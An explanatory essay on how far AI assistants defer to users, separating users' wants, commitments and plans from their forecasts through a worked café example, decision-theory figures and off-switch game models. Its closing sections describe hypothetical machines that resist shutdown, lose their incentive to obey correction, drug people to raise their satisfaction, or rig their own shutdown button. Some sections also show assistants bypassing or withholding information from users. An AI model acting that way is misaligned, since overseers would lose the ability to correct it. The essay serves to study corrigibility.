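# Deferring to Users on Their Intentions While Checking Their Predictions

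## What users assert, and what it means to defer to them

Users tell AI assistants what they want, what they have promised, what they plan to do and how they expect things to turn out. An assistant can accept these statements on the user's word or check them against other evidence. Philosophers debated the underlying issues long before AI assistants existed, in work on topics such as self-knowledge and authority. More recently, machine learning researchers have built formal models of a machine that serves a person whose goals it does not know. One proposal that draws on both fields is for the assistant to take the user's word on wants, commitments and plans but check forecasts.

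Suppose a woman is leaving a salaried job to open a café and asks an assistant for help with the paperwork. She tells it that she wants to be her own boss, that she has promised her partner she'll cap the loan, that she'll open in March, and that most cafés in her town last five years.

Her wish to be her own boss is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want, or how they say they rank outcomes, as opposed to what their choices suggest. She could be wrong about it. Perhaps she just dislikes her present manager and would no longer want the café if she had a better one. But figures about the restaurant trade couldn't show that she is wrong, because her statement is about what she wants.

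"I'll open in March" gives a plan. Behind it stands an intention, a settled decision that organises further planning: she hands in her notice in January, orders the espresso machine and turns down a wedding abroad in April. Wanting is not enough for this. She can want a sunny spring but she can't intend one, and a person who is still weighing up whether to resign has no intention to resign yet, however strong the desire. (The same words could pass for a prediction about builders and licensing officers, an ambiguity close to the one with which Elizabeth Anscombe began her book on intention.)

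The loan cap is a commitment, meaning an intention she has bound herself to keep, in this case by promising her partner. She can move the March opening to May by changing her mind, but she needs her partner to release her from the promise before she can raise the cap.

The remark about cafés is different. Taken literally, it describes how cafés in the town have fared, which a business register could settle. But she uses it to forecast how her own café will do, and a forecast is a claim about the future that events can show to be right or wrong. Forecasts are easiest to check when they are stated as probabilities. By saying "most", she gives a typical café a better than even chance of lasting five years. If her café closed in its second year, that alone would not refute her, but a register showing that most cafés closed within five years would.

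People often mix forecasts and value judgements in one sentence. If she had said that the café was "a safe enough bet", she would have been both predicting how likely it was to fail and judging how much risk was acceptable.

### Two kinds of authority

Decision authority is the right to decide what will be done, even if one is mistaken about the facts. A person has epistemic authority on a subject when they should be believed because they are more likely than the listener to be right about it. The woman has decision authority over her resignation. If she resigns because of a mistaken forecast, she has still resigned, and nobody else may withdraw the letter for her. An accountant who has watched forty cafés in the town open and close may well have epistemic authority on how long they last, but that doesn't give the accountant the right to sign or cancel her lease.

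Epistemic authority is always relative to a listener. According to *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), another person's belief has authority for a listener if the listener conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting that belief than by working the matter out herself. The belief then replaces the listener's own reasons instead of being added to them. So the café owner might be an authority on local cafés for a cousin who has never run one, but not for an assistant with access to the register. To treat her as an authority, the assistant would have to set the register aside rather than count her opinion as one piece of evidence among several.

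Zagzebski modelled this account on the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority, the authority to tell others what to do. Roughly, Raz held that the normal way to justify such authority is to show that people follow their own reasons better by obeying it than by acting on those reasons directly. Decision authority over one's own life can't depend on this justification, because the woman would then lose authority over her career to anyone with a better record of career choices.

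### Authority about oneself

First-person authority is the ordinary presumption that people know their own wants and intentions better than observers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes a view, sometimes credited to Wittgenstein, on which anyone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood the norms of conversation. The same reply would be out of place if the woman said that she wanted to be her own boss, but someone could reasonably answer her remark about cafés with "no, they don't."

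Donald Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), which opens with his 1984 essay on the subject, illustrates the boundary with a person who claims to have noticed that a house is on fire. She has special authority on whether she believes the house is on fire, but not on whether it is. Similarly, an assistant should take the word of the user who made the café remark that she expects most cafés to last, but this doesn't establish that they will. Davidson allowed that other people's evidence can overturn what someone says about her own attitudes. But he noted that, while we discount eyewitnesses' testimony once they prove short-sighted or prejudiced, a person never loses her special claim to be right about her own attitudes, even when she turns out to be wrong.

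Davidson explains this through language. The fact that people speak about their own minds without needing evidence can't explain it, since claims without evidence are not generally more reliable than claims with it. Suppose a speaker says "Wagner died happy", and she and her hearer both know that she holds this sentence true. If she also knows what she means by it, she knows which belief she has expressed. The hearer may not, because he has to interpret her words and could get them wrong. To explain why we presume that speakers know what they mean, Davidson imagined two people with no common language trying to communicate. The hearer has only the speaker's sounds and the events around them to go on. If he can interpret her at all, her words mostly mean what she intends them to mean, and it makes no sense to wonder whether she is generally getting them wrong.

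One criticism of Davidson's argument in Fricke's *Davidson y la autoridad de la primera persona* (2007) is that it explains only the part of first-person authority that comes from the fact that no two people speak exactly the same language. On that explanation, an assistant that understood the woman's English perfectly would have as much authority as she does about what she wants. Yet it would still seem wrong for the assistant to tell her what she wants.

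Richard Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, offers a different reason that does not depend on interpretation. He separates theoretical questions about one's state of mind from deliberative ones. "What was I about to do?" is theoretical, and a person answers it by discovering an intention she already had. "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative, and she answers it by deciding. Nobody else can make that decision for her. Her authority comes less from knowing best than from the matter being up to her, and she has to answer for what she decides. This account fits the March opening and the loan cap very well. It fits bare wants less well, since people go on craving things they have decided against, and Davidson's presumption provides more of the reason to defer on those.

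Both arguments concern the person's present state of mind. They don't make her a special authority on whether she will still want to be her own boss in three years, or whether running a café will make her happy. Those are forecasts too, even though they are about her.

### Utilities from the user, probabilities from the evidence

Decision theory has a compact way to state the proposal. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, kept separate from how likely the outcome is. Write u(o) for the utility of an outcome o, and p(o | a) for the probability that o comes about if she does a. The expected utility of the act is then

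EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that the act might have. For each act one lists what could happen, multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the results. The theory recommends the act with the highest total.

If the woman opens the café, she might still be trading after five years or she might have closed with debts. She is the authority on how bad those debts would be compared with another decade in an office, but not on how likely they are, and wanting the café doesn't change the odds. The proposal is to take utilities from the user and probabilities from the evidence, which can include her own forecast, weighted by how well she knows the trade. Once the utilities and probabilities are expressed as numbers, a new estimate of the café's chances can reverse the recommendation even if what she wants stays the same.

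Commitments and plans have no obvious place in the formula, but they affect how an assistant should use it. The promise to her partner rules out any version of the café that needs a larger loan. Her plan to open in March means she has already chosen an act, so the assistant can help her work out how to do it without revisiting whether to open at all, unless something turns up that she would want to know.

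Machine-learning researchers make a similar division in the assistance game, a formal model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human observes θ, the parameter that determines what is rewarded. In one example, θ is the strength of the human's preference for paperclips over staples. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either ninety of one item or fifty of each. Her actions are evidence about θ, so the robot need not take each one at face value. However, both players share the same model of how actions change the world, so the game doesn't include mistaken predictions, such as a wrong estimate of how long cafés last. Earlier experiments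 used around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let its overseers stop or correct it, even when it disagrees. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, focused on correction by a system's creators, which rational agents have a default incentive to resist. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Paul Christiano, in a 2017 post also titled *Corrigibility*, used the word more broadly to include helping people stay informed, clarify their preferences and remain in control, which applies to ordinary users too. A machine can fail to help users in these ways simply because it is overconfident. Lazarski and Fisac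 (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a task in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot interprets her moves as though she were building alone, and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it can complete that shape whatever she does.

### Three things that deferring can mean

Deferring to the café owner could mean believing her, not contradicting her, or doing what she asks. Here, an assistant believes her when it uses her statement as a premise, such as by putting five years of takings into the cash-flow projection because she said that cafés last that long. It doesn't contradict her when it leaves the statement undisputed, regardless of the estimate it would have given if she had asked. It does what she asks when it drafts the resignation letter.

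In practice these often occur separately. The assistant can tell her that the register shows cafés closing sooner than she supposes and then draft the letter, or draft it without mentioning its own bleak estimate. It can also believe everything she says about the café and still refuse a particular request, such as overstating her income on the loan form. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a related separation into the design of an agent, with deference and truthfulness as distinct objectives, both ranked above success at the task.

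Her decision authority gives the assistant a reason to do what she asks, within limits such as the loan form. It doesn't give the assistant a reason to believe her forecast, because that would require her to have epistemic authority. The assistant can still tell her the odds, since the decision remains hers. To keep quiet, it would need a further reason, perhaps that she has already seen the figures and has asked not to hear them again.

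There are four views on how far an assistant should defer to users. The first is that it should accept what users say about their wants, commitments and plans, but check their forecasts. The second, more deferential view is that it should go along with users even when their forecasts look wrong. The third, less deferential than the first, is that it should also question stated preferences, because people misjudge what they want too. The fourth is that facts and values can't be separated cleanly enough to divide authority by type of claim.

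## The case for splitting authority by type of claim

The two main reasons for taking the café owner's word on her wants, commitments and plans are that she knows more than any assistant about what she wants and that she has a right to run her own life. Neither reason applies to her claims about how long cafés last.

A user who wants to leave her job and open a café knows more about her own wishes than the assistant does. She has worked under her manager for years, and she remembers how she felt on Sunday evenings and whether she still wanted to open a café after a good holiday. The assistant has only a few paragraphs that she typed. If it overruled her about what she wants, it would be trusting its reading of a short text over her own judgement. But the assistant can get better evidence than she has about whether cafés last. Most of the cafés she has noticed are still open, because other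 businesses have replaced the ones that closed. She also hopes that cafés last, and people tend to be less careful with evidence for what they hope. The assistant can search a business register in seconds, and the register lists closed cafés as well as open ones.

She has a right to run her own life, and she will have to repay the debts if the café closes, so she can reasonably object to anyone else choosing which risks she takes. That right doesn't give her authority over how often cafés in the town have closed, because that is a matter of fact.

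Correcting her forecast can even help her exercise the right. She wants a café that lasts, and if she resigns because she has misjudged the odds, she may end up with less of what she wants. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill held that nobody but the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. Opening a café is a risk of this kind.

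Mistakes about facts are also easier to catch than mistakes about what a user wants. An assistant is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. If it gives each of a hundred new cafés a 30% chance of lasting five years, about thirty should still be open then, and its developer can count them. The developer has no similar record of how much a user minds debt. The obvious way to find out is to ask her, as the proposal recommends.

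### The café in numbers

Some illustrative figures show how the split works. Suppose she rates a café that is still trading after five years at 100, a café that closes with debts at −60, and staying in her job at 0. If p is the probability of success, then

EU(open) = 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

She thinks she has an 80% chance, which makes opening worth 160 × 0.8 − 60 = 68, far better than staying. The assistant searches the register, allows for her premises and experience, and estimates 30%. Opening is then worth 160 × 0.3 − 60 = −12, so by her own values she would do better to stay. The two options are equally good when 160p = 60, or p = 37.5%.

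The assistant should tell her that about 30% of cafés like hers last five years, and where that figure comes from. It should also tell her that, given how she rates the outcomes, opening makes sense only if the chance of lasting that long is above 37.5%. If she still wants the resignation letter, the assistant should draft it.

She and the assistant are fifty percentage points apart, but they don't have to settle on a figure. She only needs to decide whether she has good grounds for thinking her chance is better than 37.5%, the turning point. If it were 50%, her original forecast would have been much too high, but opening would still be worth 20.

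The turning point also lets her check her own ratings. If success is better than staying by G and failure is worse than staying by L, the turning point is L / (G + L), which here is 60/160. This calculation doesn't use the register. Few people have thought of debt as "minus sixty", but most can say whether they would resign for a three-in-eight chance of success. If she says she would resign for a one-in-four chance, then −60 overstates how much she minds failing. Her answer implies a rating of about −33, which makes opening worth about 7 at a 30% chance. Her answer has reversed the advice without any change in the forecast.

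The assistant should not change the −60 unless she revises it. Small changes to it would let the assistant justify whichever choice it favoured. At a 30% chance of success, opening is worth 2 if failure is rated −40, which favours going ahead, but −1.5 if failure is rated −45, which favours not opening. No evidence about cafés could show which rating was right. An assistant that leaned towards caution could lower the rating, and one whose developer earned commission on business loans could raise it. The assistant can still supply facts that she may have missed when she chose the rating. If she imagined owing £20,000 and the lease could leave her owing £50,000, it should tell her so and let her decide whether failure now looks worse.

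The assistant can check her forecast and still use what she knows about the trade. Suppose she mentions that the hospital next door has signed a contract to buy its staff lunches from her. The register couldn't have included that, and the assistant might raise its estimate to 45%, which makes opening worth 12. It would do so because the contract is evidence, and it would raise the estimate just as much if her accountant had mentioned the contract.

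The figures can also help her assess a third option, which is to test the idea before she resigns. If she could learn in advance whether the café would succeed, she would open only in the 30% of cases where it would, and her expected result would rise from 0 to 30. No real test is that good, but she could learn something by running a market stall for a summer, and on these figures that might be worth considerable effort.

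This helps her only if 30% is a better estimate than 80%. If the real chance were 50%, an assistant that talked her out of opening would have left her 20 worse off.

### The same division in politics and economics

Several theorists have proposed dividing authority among groups of people in a similar way. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes a system he called futarchy. Voters elect representatives who decide how to measure national welfare, and speculators predict which policies would raise it. For each proposed policy, they trade assets that pay out according to the later welfare measure. Trades in one market stand only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in another stand only if it doesn't. If prices are clearly higher in the first market, which means speculators expect the policy to raise welfare, the policy becomes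 law.

Hanson wanted betting markets to make the forecasts because people who forecast badly in them lose money, whereas a voter with a mistaken view about tariffs loses almost nothing by it. The welfare measure corresponds to the café owner's utilities, and the market prices correspond to the register. Hanson's proposal goes further than the one for assistants, because the market's forecast decides the policy once voters' representatives have fixed the measure. The café owner can still choose to open after being told that opening is worth −12.

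In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the Paul Christiano who wrote about corrigibility) argued that citizens should choose society's aims, including how to trade one off against another, while legislators, administrators and experts work out the means. He based this on equality, not on citizens being especially wise about aims. He argued that each person's interests matter equally, so each should have an equal say in what society is for. On this view, an economist's knowledge of monetary policy doesn't entitle them to a larger say in how much unemployment is acceptable.

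Christiano's division raises a problem that also affects assistants. Citizens who can't follow the experts' reasoning can't easily tell whether the experts are pursuing the chosen aims or their own. In a 2012 essay on experts and citizens, he looked for an answer in people whose understanding overlaps, such as politicians and their advisers, who follow enough of the experts' work to check parts of it and can explain it to others. The café owner is in much the same position with the 30%. She can't audit the assistant's reasoning in full, but she can ask to see the register entries and show them to an accountant. (Doctors and patients divide decisions along similar lines.)

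The most formal version of this argument comes from economics. Economists usually accept that if everyone affected prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler argued that this principle fails when people agree on an option only because they disagree about the facts. Their example is a duel that two gentlemen both want to fight because each expects to win.

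Suppose, for illustration, that each man values winning the duel at 10, losing it at −40 and calling it off at 0. He will want to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 80%. If each puts his own chance at 90%, each expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and they agree to fight. But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is badly wrong. No single estimate of the odds would make both of them want to fight. Since one man must win and the other lose, the pair loses a total of 30 whatever the odds are.

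Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore required society to follow unanimous preferences only in choices whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. They also assumed that each individual, and society as a whole, maximises expected utility. From these assumptions they derived a rule that combines tastes and beliefs separately. Society's utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. Society then uses both to choose.

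Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, called the duellists' kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in a paper first circulated in the 1990s. People may disagree about both the facts and what matters, and the two disagreements can cancel out so that everyone favours the same option. For example, the café owner could favour opening because she expects to succeed, while her partner privately expects the café to fail within a year and favours opening because failure would cure her of the idea. If they shared a forecast, at least one of them would stop favouring the opening. If both put the chance of success at 30%, she would rather stay in her job, and if both put it at 80%, her partner would rather she stayed. An assistant would therefore be wrong to treat their agreement as a reason to open the café.

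The theorem only partly supports the proposal. It describes how a society should combine several people's views, whereas opening the café is one person's decision. It also derives society's probabilities entirely from its members' probabilities, so it can't account for a register that none of them has read. The reason for weakening the unanimity principle still applies, though. When the woman says she would rather open the café than stay, she is relying on her forecast as well as her values, so treating that preference as beyond question would mean accepting the 80% too. Under the split, the assistant defers to how she ranks the outcomes (a lasting café, a closed one, the old job), which doesn't depend on the odds.

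### How far developers have adopted the split

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how they want their models to behave. Parts of both fit the split well, although neither company states it outright.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec separates objective questions from subjective ones as part of a rule against sycophancy, which means shifting an answer, without new evidence, towards what the user believes or wants to hear (OpenAI, 2025). On objective questions, the facts in the answer should stay the same regardless of the user's phrasing or opinion. The café owner should therefore get the same figure whether she asks how long local cafés last or asks the assistant to agree that most of them last five years. On subjective questions, the model can explain how it interpreted the question and give its reasons, and if she wants her work assessed, it should offer constructive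 criticism.

One of OpenAI's examples involves both kinds of question. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room, and the poem ignores the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. OpenAI approves a reply that praises the poem, points out that it doesn't follow the pattern, and adds that this is perfectly fine. It rejects an equally friendly reply that doesn't mention the pattern. The user can write however she likes, but the model should still mention a fact she may not have noticed.

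OpenAI treats moral questions differently. By default, it wants the model to give a balanced answer where reasonable people disagree and a plain answer where there is no real moral ambiguity (its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports). Even when it answers plainly, the model shouldn't try to persuade the user. The proposal to split authority is less useful here. If the café owner says it would be wrong to lay off her first barista after six months, she isn't making a forecast, and she may not think she is only stating a preference.

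In an example from the same version of the Model Spec, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI rules out a confident yes, even as a white lie to ease the user's anxiety. In the approved reply, the model sympathises, says it can't predict how the girlfriend will respond, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. That is reasonable when there is nothing like a register to consult. A similar reply would be poor in the café case, because an assistant that merely declined to predict would leave the woman believing her 80%.

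Another part of the document does cover her case. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The gap between 80% and 30% is surely material. Users can switch this default off only by explicit instruction, so the model can't treat mere excitement about the café as a request for silence.

OpenAI has revised the document twice since the summer of 2026. In August it clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The café owner's remark becomes such a premise once she asks for a cash-flow projection that assumes five years of takings. The notes give only the topic of the change, so it is unclear whether the model should correct her before it builds the spreadsheet or alongside it. When users show signs of mania, according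 to another entry, a model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs.

In the larger October 2026 revision, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which include honesty and human agency. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. It kept objectivity as a default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks the user would like to hear it. So the café owner can ask for the most optimistic case for opening, perhaps to rehearse for a meeting with her bank.

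The revised text also limits how a model may use its guesses about the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can consider how the user might react to information she lacks, and it can raise consequences she may have overlooked, such as regretting an angry email (OpenAI's example). But it mustn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Suppose the assistant is confident that the café owner will drop the plan once she has thought about the 30% figure overnight. It can tell her the figure and suggest that she wait a day, but if she tells it to send the resignation letter tonight, it shouldn't hold the letter back because of that guess.

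Mowshowitz reads the passage as telling the model to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. His main complaint about the revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That matters for the split because few people would object to a model that mentions an angry email's drawbacks, and the disagreements start with users who have heard the odds and don't believe them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the text.

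*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomy among the things that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, should attend to when it helps someone. This includes the user's right to make decisions about matters within her own life and purview. In the document's example, a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the way the user wants.

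The disagreement about the bug could well be factual, since Claude might expect the user's fix to fail. Anthropic still asks Claude to respect the user's authority to decide. The example doesn't require Claude to believe the fix will work or to hide its doubts. In the café case, this approach leads to the same result as the split, because Claude would tell the woman the odds and then help with the letter.

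The split matches Claude's guidelines less closely on what users want. Askell and colleagues describe users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which gives them a great deal of authority over their own values. But Claude should also work out the goals behind a request and give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. If the café owner wrote that she had to resign this week or she would fall apart, Claude might respond to her distress as well as drafting the letter. Under a strict version of the split, it would take her word that she wanted to go.

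Neither company fully adopts the split. Under Anthropic's passage on autonomy, the user's authority depends on whose decision it is, whatever kind of claim the user makes. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy does depend on the kind of question, but it governs the model's answers, not which of the user's statements the model should use as premises. Both companies' guidance is least developed on commitments. OpenAI mentions a user's "deeper commitments" as something reflection might bring to mind, but that doesn't amount to treating her promise to cap the loan as a fixed limit on the plans the model proposes.

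Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a proposal from outside the two companies, is a closer match. Forethought, a research organisation, drafted text that a developer could add to a document like these, and described its conclusions as very tentative. The draft has the assistant advise the user and leave decisions to them. When the assistant disagrees, it should say so openly, give its reason and move on. Because "it's their decision, not yours", the assistant should help if the user still wants it to, unless helping would be harmful.

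One of Forethought's worked examples resembles the café case. A product manager at a bank is restless and thinks about starting a company. In the suggested reply, the assistant asks what is behind the restlessness and learns that the work feels monotonous and lacks meaning. The assistant takes the manager's word on what is wrong with the present job, but it questions the forecast that a start-up would fix it, since plenty of founders find that life monotonous too, with more stress.

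In another example, an executive at OpenAI is dividing computing power between teams and wants to give little to the safety team. The executive dismisses the team's warnings as science fiction and says there have never been any important failures. The assistant replies that many experts take the risks seriously, and asks whether the decision should take their views into account. It then helps the executive explain the small allocation honestly.

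Forethought's draft differs from the split on when the assistant should speak up. Under the draft, the assistant should be readier to disagree when the stakes are high, as they are with a resignation and a loan. But it should generally hold back a new consideration if the user is likely to find it preachy or irrelevant, and it should not challenge how she has framed a decision if that would frustrate her. An assistant following this advice could say nothing to a café owner who had made it plain that she was tired of warnings, even if nobody had yet shown her the register.

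## The case for deferring even when the user's forecast looks wrong

When the café owner puts her chance of success at 80% and the assistant puts it at 30%, the assistant could be the one who is badly wrong. The register might list a café that changed hands as closed. The assistant might have misjudged her premises or missed something everyone on the street knows. If it uses its own estimate to judge hers, nobody is checking the assistant's estimate. For this reason, some researchers want machines to leave decisions with people even when the machine's estimates favor a different choice.

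Under the split between intentions and predictions, the assistant already drafts a user's resignation letter, because the decision to resign is hers. The argument for deferring further is that her judgement is a safeguard against the assistant's mistakes, which matters most when she has left it some discretion. Suppose she asks it to book whichever builder will finish by March, and adds that she expects it to be Harris. Based on its records, the assistant thinks a rival firm is more likely to finish by then. Under the split, it could book the rival, since her remark about Harris is a forecast. On the more deferential view, it should show her the records and let her choose, or book Harris if it can't reach her.

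### What a machine gains by waiting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put the argument into a model with one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It doesn't know U, only how likely the various values are, and it aims to get her as much as it can. It can act at once, which is worth the average of U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. If she knows U and never errs, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

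E[wait] = E[max(U, 0)]

The value of waiting is the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, so it can't be lower than the average of U or lower than 0. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

People do err, so suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Now let the human err at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 0.6(1 − e) and a bad one with probability 0.4e, so waiting is worth

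10 × 0.6(1 − e) − 10 × 0.4e = 6 − 10e

Waiting for the user has a higher expected value than acting at once as long as her error rate, e, is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that leans towards acting should wait for anyone who errs less often than it would, even if she isn't a good forecaster.

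The user can be even less reliable and still worth deferring to when a mistake would lose more than a success would gain. If the machine estimates a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, acting is worth 4.5 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the probability that she decides wrongly. Waiting is therefore better if she errs less than about 34% of the time, compared with 5% if the possible gain and loss were equal.

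These calculations use the machine's probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 99% chance that an action is good, but only 60% of such actions turn out well, and the human errs 10% of the time. By its estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 8.9, so it acts. At the true rate, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. Repeating the calculation wouldn't expose the mistake, because the error is in the 99% estimate, but a person who can still say no might catch it.

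In the café case she proposes the action and the assistant could refuse to help. Suppose that refusing would keep her in her job, which she rates at 0. If the assistant helps her decide instead, and she errs at rate e about whether her café would last, the result is worth

0.3 × 100(1 − e) − 0.7 × 60e = 30 − 72e

on the assistant's own estimate of 30%. That is better than refusing as long as she errs less than about 42% of the time. She might well manage this, since she knows things about her café that no register records. But if she is set on opening whatever she hears, her decision tells the assistant nothing about the café's chances, and opening is worth −12 on its figures. The off-switch game then gives it no reason to defer. The remaining reason is her right to run her own life.

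Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring to people who err too often doesn't make sense. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

### Telling her first

The machine can lower the user's error rate by giving her relevant facts before she decides. In the earlier example, where the action is worth +10 or −10, suppose she would get 45 decisions in 100 wrong on her own. Waiting is then worth 1.5, less than the 2 from acting. Suppose also that 20 of those 45 errors come from a factual premise that the machine can correct. If it corrects the premise and then waits, she errs 25 times in 100 and waiting is worth 3.5, which makes deferring the best option.

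A probability alone helps the user less than a correction. If the machine tells her only that 60% of such actions are good, she can average 2 by approving everything, or do better by using her own judgement if it is good enough. But if she relies on the machine's figure and approves every proposal, her approval no longer protects her from its mistakes. For her judgement to serve as a safeguard, the assistant should explain its estimate and ask her what it might have missed.

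Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows whether its deletion code suits the old system or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs:

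| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user's best policy is to approve only if she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant that shares a rational user's aims can have reason to bypass her. But if it can tell her which code it has, she can reject code that doesn't match her system, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

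Garber and colleagues proved more generally that, in their model, always deferring is among the best strategies if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. This isn't guaranteed if the assistant can pass on only part of it. In some of their games, giving the assistant one more possible message makes it go from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. Their model also assumes that the user is rational, that she and the assistant have the same payoffs, that they interact once and that asking has no downside. The last assumption fails for the café owner, who can't run a kitchen while approving every order of milk.

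Giving the user more information doesn't always help her either. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found that an assistant with exactly the user's goals can sometimes serve her best by limiting what she sees. It might do this to signal something it can't tell her any other way, or to learn her preferences from the choices she then makes. The second reason doesn't apply if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly, as a user typing to it can.

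The assistant may also hide information to make the user's decision easier. Emmons and colleagues considered a user who errs more often when two options are close in value. If the full facts make the options look closer, she may choose better without some of them. An assistant could use this as an excuse to keep the 30% from the café owner. It is safer to start with one figure and let her ask for the rest. Emmons and colleagues note that a user can still form calibrated beliefs if she knows how the assistant decides what to show and hide, but few users know this.

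### When the uncertainty runs out

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it is unsure whether the human would want the action. As it becomes surer, it has less reason to wait. If wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad, a robot that is 60% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

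Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves nine times in ten and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Asking gains only half a point, so the assistant does better to book without asking if her answer misleads it more than about 1.2% of the time. That could happen because of a bad connection, or because she is deceiving herself about what she likes.

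Neth also distinguishes listening to the user from deferring to her. If 2% of her answers are misleading, an assistant that obeys the answer gets slightly less than 40. One that asks but books even after a "no" still gets 40. It puts the chance that a rejection is a mistake at only about 16%, but books anyway because a booking she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want loses only 5. Overriding her may be reasonable if the assistant's starting probabilities are sensible, but if they are strange, she can't correct them by refusing.

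A related problem is called fully updated deference. A machine that is uncertain about people's values has a reason to learn from them, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to let them correct it. If it can foresee reaching that point, it may even have a reason to avoid being stopped now, so that it can finish learning and then act. Defenders of the approach reply that a machine that has learned people's values correctly does no harm by acting on them. They say the danger is that the machine never considered the true values as a possibility, so more evidence only makes it more confident in a wrong answer. I think they identify the fault correctly, but their reply gives people no remedy when the machine is confident and wrong.

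*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples of that failure, where errors in the machine's model of what people value remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues (2015) imagined a similar case, in which programmers build a machine to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

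Soares and colleagues looked instead for a way to reward a machine for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the reward is too small, the machine gains by preventing the press, and if it is too large, the machine gains by provoking one. They tried setting the reward so that the machine would be indifferent to the press, but this led to odd behaviour. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Under their rule, it values each plan as if nobody will press the button. It therefore prefers to build an arm that presses the button on tails, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads and the machine gets 10.

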